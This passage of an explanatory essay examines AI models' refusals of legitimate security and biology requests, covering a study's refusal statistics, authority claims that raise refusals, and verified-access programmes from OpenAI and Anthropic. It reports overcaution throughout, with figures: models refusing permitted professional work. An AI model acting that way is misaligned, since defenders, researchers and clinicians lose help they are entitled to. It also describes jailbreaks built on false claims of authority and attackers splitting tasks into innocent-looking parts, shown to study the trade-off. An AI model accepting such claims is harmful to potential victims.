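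The overall meaning of a request predicted refusal better than individual words did. Given one refused request and one answered request, a classifier trained on a numerical summary of each request's meaning gave the refused one a higher score 83% of the time. A classifier trained on the presence of attack words and statements of authority did so 57% of the time, and guessing would give 50%.

Campbell and colleagues conclude that models refuse requests that resemble harmful content. This would fit the earlier finding that some models' activations for harmless look-alikes are close to those for harmful prompts. But the classifier shows only that the refused requests had something in common. Campbell and colleagues didn't measure how close those requests were to harmful ones, and they leave open what the models had learned to recognise.

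### Problems with counting the refusals

A program counted the refusals by searching for phrases such as "potentially malicious" and "could be used for". A good answer that told a student to quarantine a potentially malicious file would therefore count as a refusal. Such mistakes are most likely in malware analysis, which had the second-highest refusal rate.

Three of the researchers checked 200 replies by hand. The program had marked 50% of them as refusals, while the researchers marked 35%. The two agreed on 80% of the replies, so 35 of the 100 replies the program flagged were not refusals and five of the 100 it passed were. If the same error rates applied to all 2,390 replies, about 100 of the 291 counted refusals would be false, but the program would have missed about 105 real ones. The overall rate of 12.2% could then be roughly right, although the rates for individual tasks could still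 be badly wrong. The lower hand count therefore doesn't show that the published rates are upper bounds, as Campbell and colleagues conclude from it.

All three models date from 2024, so these percentages are a poor guide to current models. But Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders still faced high refusal rates across the leading models in August 2026, which suggests that the problem persisted.

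The study also can't show that adversarial training caused the refusals, because it didn't compare any model before and after such training. It included no requests from real attackers, so it can't show whether Claude's higher refusal rate came with better detection of attackers or just more reluctance to discuss security.

### Stating authority and getting refused

In the competition, the models refused more often when users indicated their role. They refused 21.8% of requests that contained a sign of authority, such as "I'm on the blue team" (the defending side), and 11.6% of those without one. Among requests with attack vocabulary, the rates were 50.0% and 28.7%.

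The 50.0% figure may represent only five refusals among ten requests, which would fit the published percentages. The comparison of 21.8% with 11.6% is sounder because it covers between 100 and 150 requests with signs of authority. However, the researchers found these signs by searching for keywords. These included "authorized" and "blue team", but also "our network" and "competition", which people can use without claiming permission.

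Students may also have been more likely to explain themselves when they knew a request sounded bad. To account for this, Campbell and colleagues had a language model rewrite the requests to remove signs of authority while keeping the technical content. The refusal rate on the same tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%, a drop of about ten refusals.

This is better evidence than the first comparison, but the rewriting changed more than the claim. One student asked Llama for a tool to try default passwords on every web app on a network, for "a cybersecurity competition try-out" and "to train our cyber athletes", and Llama refused. The rewritten request mentioned "a cybersecurity challenge" and gave the purpose as "to enhance our skills", and Llama answered it. The second version still suggests a contest, so the difference may have come from other changes in the wording.

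Chance could also account for some of the fall, because a model may refuse a request once and answer it the next time. The paper describes rewriting the requests that models had refused. If the researchers resubmitted only those, the refusal rate could not have risen. Resending the original requests would have shown how many refusals disappeared by chance.

### Did models learn this from jailbreaks?

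Campbell and colleagues offer two explanations. A justification may alert the model that a request is sensitive, or the model may have learned from jailbreaks that people who claim authority are often lying. "I'm a security researcher" is a common opening for a jailbreak. If developers train a model to refuse many prompts that begin this way and show it few honest ones, the claim becomes a spurious feature, much as a fictional frame can.

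The second explanation would be a clear case of adversarial training harming people who aren't adversaries. Testing it would require two copies of the same model with the same training, except that one copy also learns to refuse jailbreaks containing false claims of authority. The other copy would get an equal number of jailbreaks without such claims. Researchers would then give both copies legitimate requests, each in one version with a claim and one without, and calculate:

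$$\Delta=\big[R_J(\text{claim})-R_J(\text{no claim})\big]-\big[R_0(\text{claim})-R_0(\text{no claim})\big]$$

*R<sub>J</sub>* is the refusal rate of the copy trained on false claims, and *R*<sub>0</sub> is that of the other copy. Suppose the first copy refuses 22% of requests with a claim and 12% without one, while the second refuses 13% and 12%. Δ is then 10 − 1 = 9 percentage points, and training on false claims would be the likely cause. If both copies refused 22% and 12%, Δ would be zero, and something else would have to explain why they refuse more requests with a claim.

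A third copy of the model could be trained on both the jailbreaks and honest claims paired with good answers. If the extra refusals disappeared, developers would know both what caused them and how to fix them. The test should also include malicious requests with claims of authority, because a model could score well on the legitimate requests by accepting every claim.

### Attackers can claim authority too

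Believing every claim of authority would be a serious weakness, since an attacker can make a false one in a single sentence. Suppose that 1,000 people ask a model for a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a security flaw), and that 20 of them plan to misuse it. Suppose also that 98 of the 980 honest users and 10 of the 20 attackers claim to have authority. A request with a claim then has about a 9% chance of coming from an attacker, compared with about 1% for a request without one. Treating the claim as a sign of higher risk would therefore be correct, even though more than nine in ten of the users who make it are honest.

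Acting on that suspicion works badly, however, because a claim no longer separates attackers from defenders once attackers know how the model treats it. If the model refuses everyone who makes a claim, attackers can leave it out, and the model then refuses 98 defenders and stops no attackers. If it answers only people who make a claim, all 20 attackers will make one.

More detail helps the model tell professionals from attackers only if an attacker would find the detail hard to invent. A convincing account of a penetration test, in which a company pays specialists to break into its own systems, takes more effort to write than "I'm authorised", but another language model could write one in seconds. An attacker can also copy an honest message word for word, as the poisoner could copy the toxicologist's. The model then has no basis for treating the two senders differently.

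Biology has the same difficulty. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* points out that a scientist and someone pursuing a biological weapon could ask many of the same questions. Someone building a weapon could also split the project into dozens of tasks that look innocent. Seeing the whole conversation would help detect this, but it wouldn't establish whether the sender worked in a legitimate laboratory.

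Safe-completion training encourages a model to give a partial answer that is appropriate for everyone who might be asking. That may be enough for a student who wants to understand an attack, but a penetration tester often needs the part the model leaves out.

### The same request from a verified user

Developers have therefore started checking users' identities outside the conversation. OpenAI began a trial in February 2026, described in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*. Its later post, *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), shows how the reply to the same request changes with the user's access.

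A user asks for a working exploit for a published flaw in React, a widely used tool for building websites. If the user has ordinary access, either the chat is blocked or GPT-5.5 declines and offers alternatives, such as a program that checks for vulnerable versions. If the user has verified access, the model writes a deliberately vulnerable server, an exploit and instructions. Both responses may be reasonable, because OpenAI knows more about the verified user than the message reveals.

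The user then asks to test the exploit on a live server. GPT-5.5 declines even when the user has verified access, but GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version trained to be more permissive, carries out the request. OpenAI limited that version to a smaller group, with stronger verification and monitoring for misuse.

In August, OpenAI expanded the scheme and published figures in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders GPT-5.6 Sol without the separate filters that screen security requests. Daybreak Red gives them models trained for security work. OpenAI measured how often each model completed advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or combining several flaws into one attack.

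| Model and access | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Retraining GPT-5.6 Sol made a very large difference on this test, but removing the filters made almost none, because the model itself refused nearly everything. A verification scheme that changes only the filters can therefore leave a professional facing the same refusals when they come from the model.

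OpenAI designed the test around especially risky requests and recommends Daybreak Blue for more routine work, including malware analysis and incident response, so the test doesn't show that Daybreak Blue is useless. One of OpenAI's example prompts asks for a complete macOS tool that gets around password prompts and decrypts the cookies in a Chrome browser. Such a tool would be very useful to a thief, and most people would want a widely available model to refuse the request. A 95% completion rate is good only if OpenAI has vetted the users properly.

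Fewer refusals didn't always mean better work. GPT-5.6-Cyber scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of finding flaws and reporting them. OpenAI attributes this to GPT-5.6-Cyber sometimes writing shorter, less detailed reports. But the chief technology officer of the security firm SpecterOps said the model had finished work in under a day that earlier models hadn't resolved after weeks of intermittent effort. OpenAI chose to publish that testimonial, so it is weaker evidence than the test.

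OpenAI again separated vetted users from everyone else with its next model, GPT-6 Astra, planning to offer advanced security work to a group of testers first and to Daybreak Blue users later. In November it released a specialised version, described in *GPT‑6 Cyber*, which it trained to find exploitable flaws while staying within the scope that researchers set. A scope is more definite than a job title because the model can check whether a server is on the agreed list, but someone still has to confirm that the person who wrote the list had the right to do so.

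### Who qualifies for verified access

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has offered three levels of access since October.

| Level | Permitted work | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Two weeks |
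| Specialized | Testing critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, for up to 25 users | None |

Individuals need a paid plan and government photo ID, and may have to take a live selfie. A penetration testing firm applying for Red Team access needs evidence such as a recognised accreditation or recent credit for discovering a vulnerability. Smaller firms can instead show a year-old business registration, two certified testers, public information about their services and proof of recent work. Anthropic works with the US government to review applications for Specialized access.

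Several of the tasks that models refused in the student competition would now fall under Defense access. A student could apply as an individual or through a university, but someone first refused in the middle of an attack couldn't wait two days for approval. Approval can be faster, though. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, describes a researcher who was blocked by Anthropic's system in the morning and approved about three hours later. The newsletter suggests that published work tied to a specific organisation helped early applicants, which would favour established researchers over students.

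Verification leaves out some legitimate users. Anthropic may turn down an organisation because it cannot confirm what the organisation does, because of the legal environment where it operates, or because it mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers. Security firms need separate approval to use their access on clients' systems. Anthropic also warns that approved users may still have permitted work refused or blocked, and OpenAI gives a similar warning about its own scheme.

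Everyone else still depends on the ordinary safeguards, which can become stricter as models become more capable. When Anthropic redeployed Claude Fable 5 in 2026 with a new security classifier, the company acknowledged that the classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The classifier was separate from the model's training, but a programmer whose work it interrupted would notice little difference between the two.

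Restricting what users receive can make some of these checks unnecessary. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that direct access poses the greatest risk, because a malicious user can steer the model. Business customers can instead have Mythos 5 scan their own code and return a list of flaws with suggested fixes, but they can't ask it for an exploit. This works for jobs with a predictable product, such as a patch, but it wouldn't help the toxicologist, whose next question depends on the last answer.

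### Biologists, clinicians and people without credentials

Developers have published less about how their models serve other professions. When Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology safeguards in August, it said that healthcare professionals would also get more help with clinical tasks. Anthropic reported a large drop in switches to a weaker model, but that figure covers all users, so the improvement for professionals could be much smaller.

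Because dual-use questions still went to the weaker model, Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development" and said it intended to offer trusted access for this work. The weaker model might answer the toxicologist's question about published colchicine concentrations well, but nobody can tell from the rate of switching alone.

OpenAI similarly concedes in *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers" doing beneficial work. The programme offers less restricted services to selected institutions that have agreements with the company. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* invites organisations to apply to use OpenAI's main models for legitimate biology. *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes a specialised model with two levels of access,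 each with its own biological safeguards. Academic laboratories at US universities can apply for the model through a separate process.

These schemes are designed for institutions, so a toxicologist at a large university is more likely to get access than one who works alone as an expert witness. The Daybreak completion rates apply only to security, so it is unclear how much the schemes reduce refusals.

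Many people with unusual needs have no credential that would show their request is legitimate. A novelist may want to write a convincing poisoning scene, and the model trained in the *CHASE* experiment refused most requests set in games or fiction. A defence lawyer can prove bar membership, but that wouldn't show why a client's case requires details of how a bomb works. Unless developers find a way to verify why users are asking as well as who they are, these users will depend on how well the ordinary model handles a request from someone it knows nothing about.
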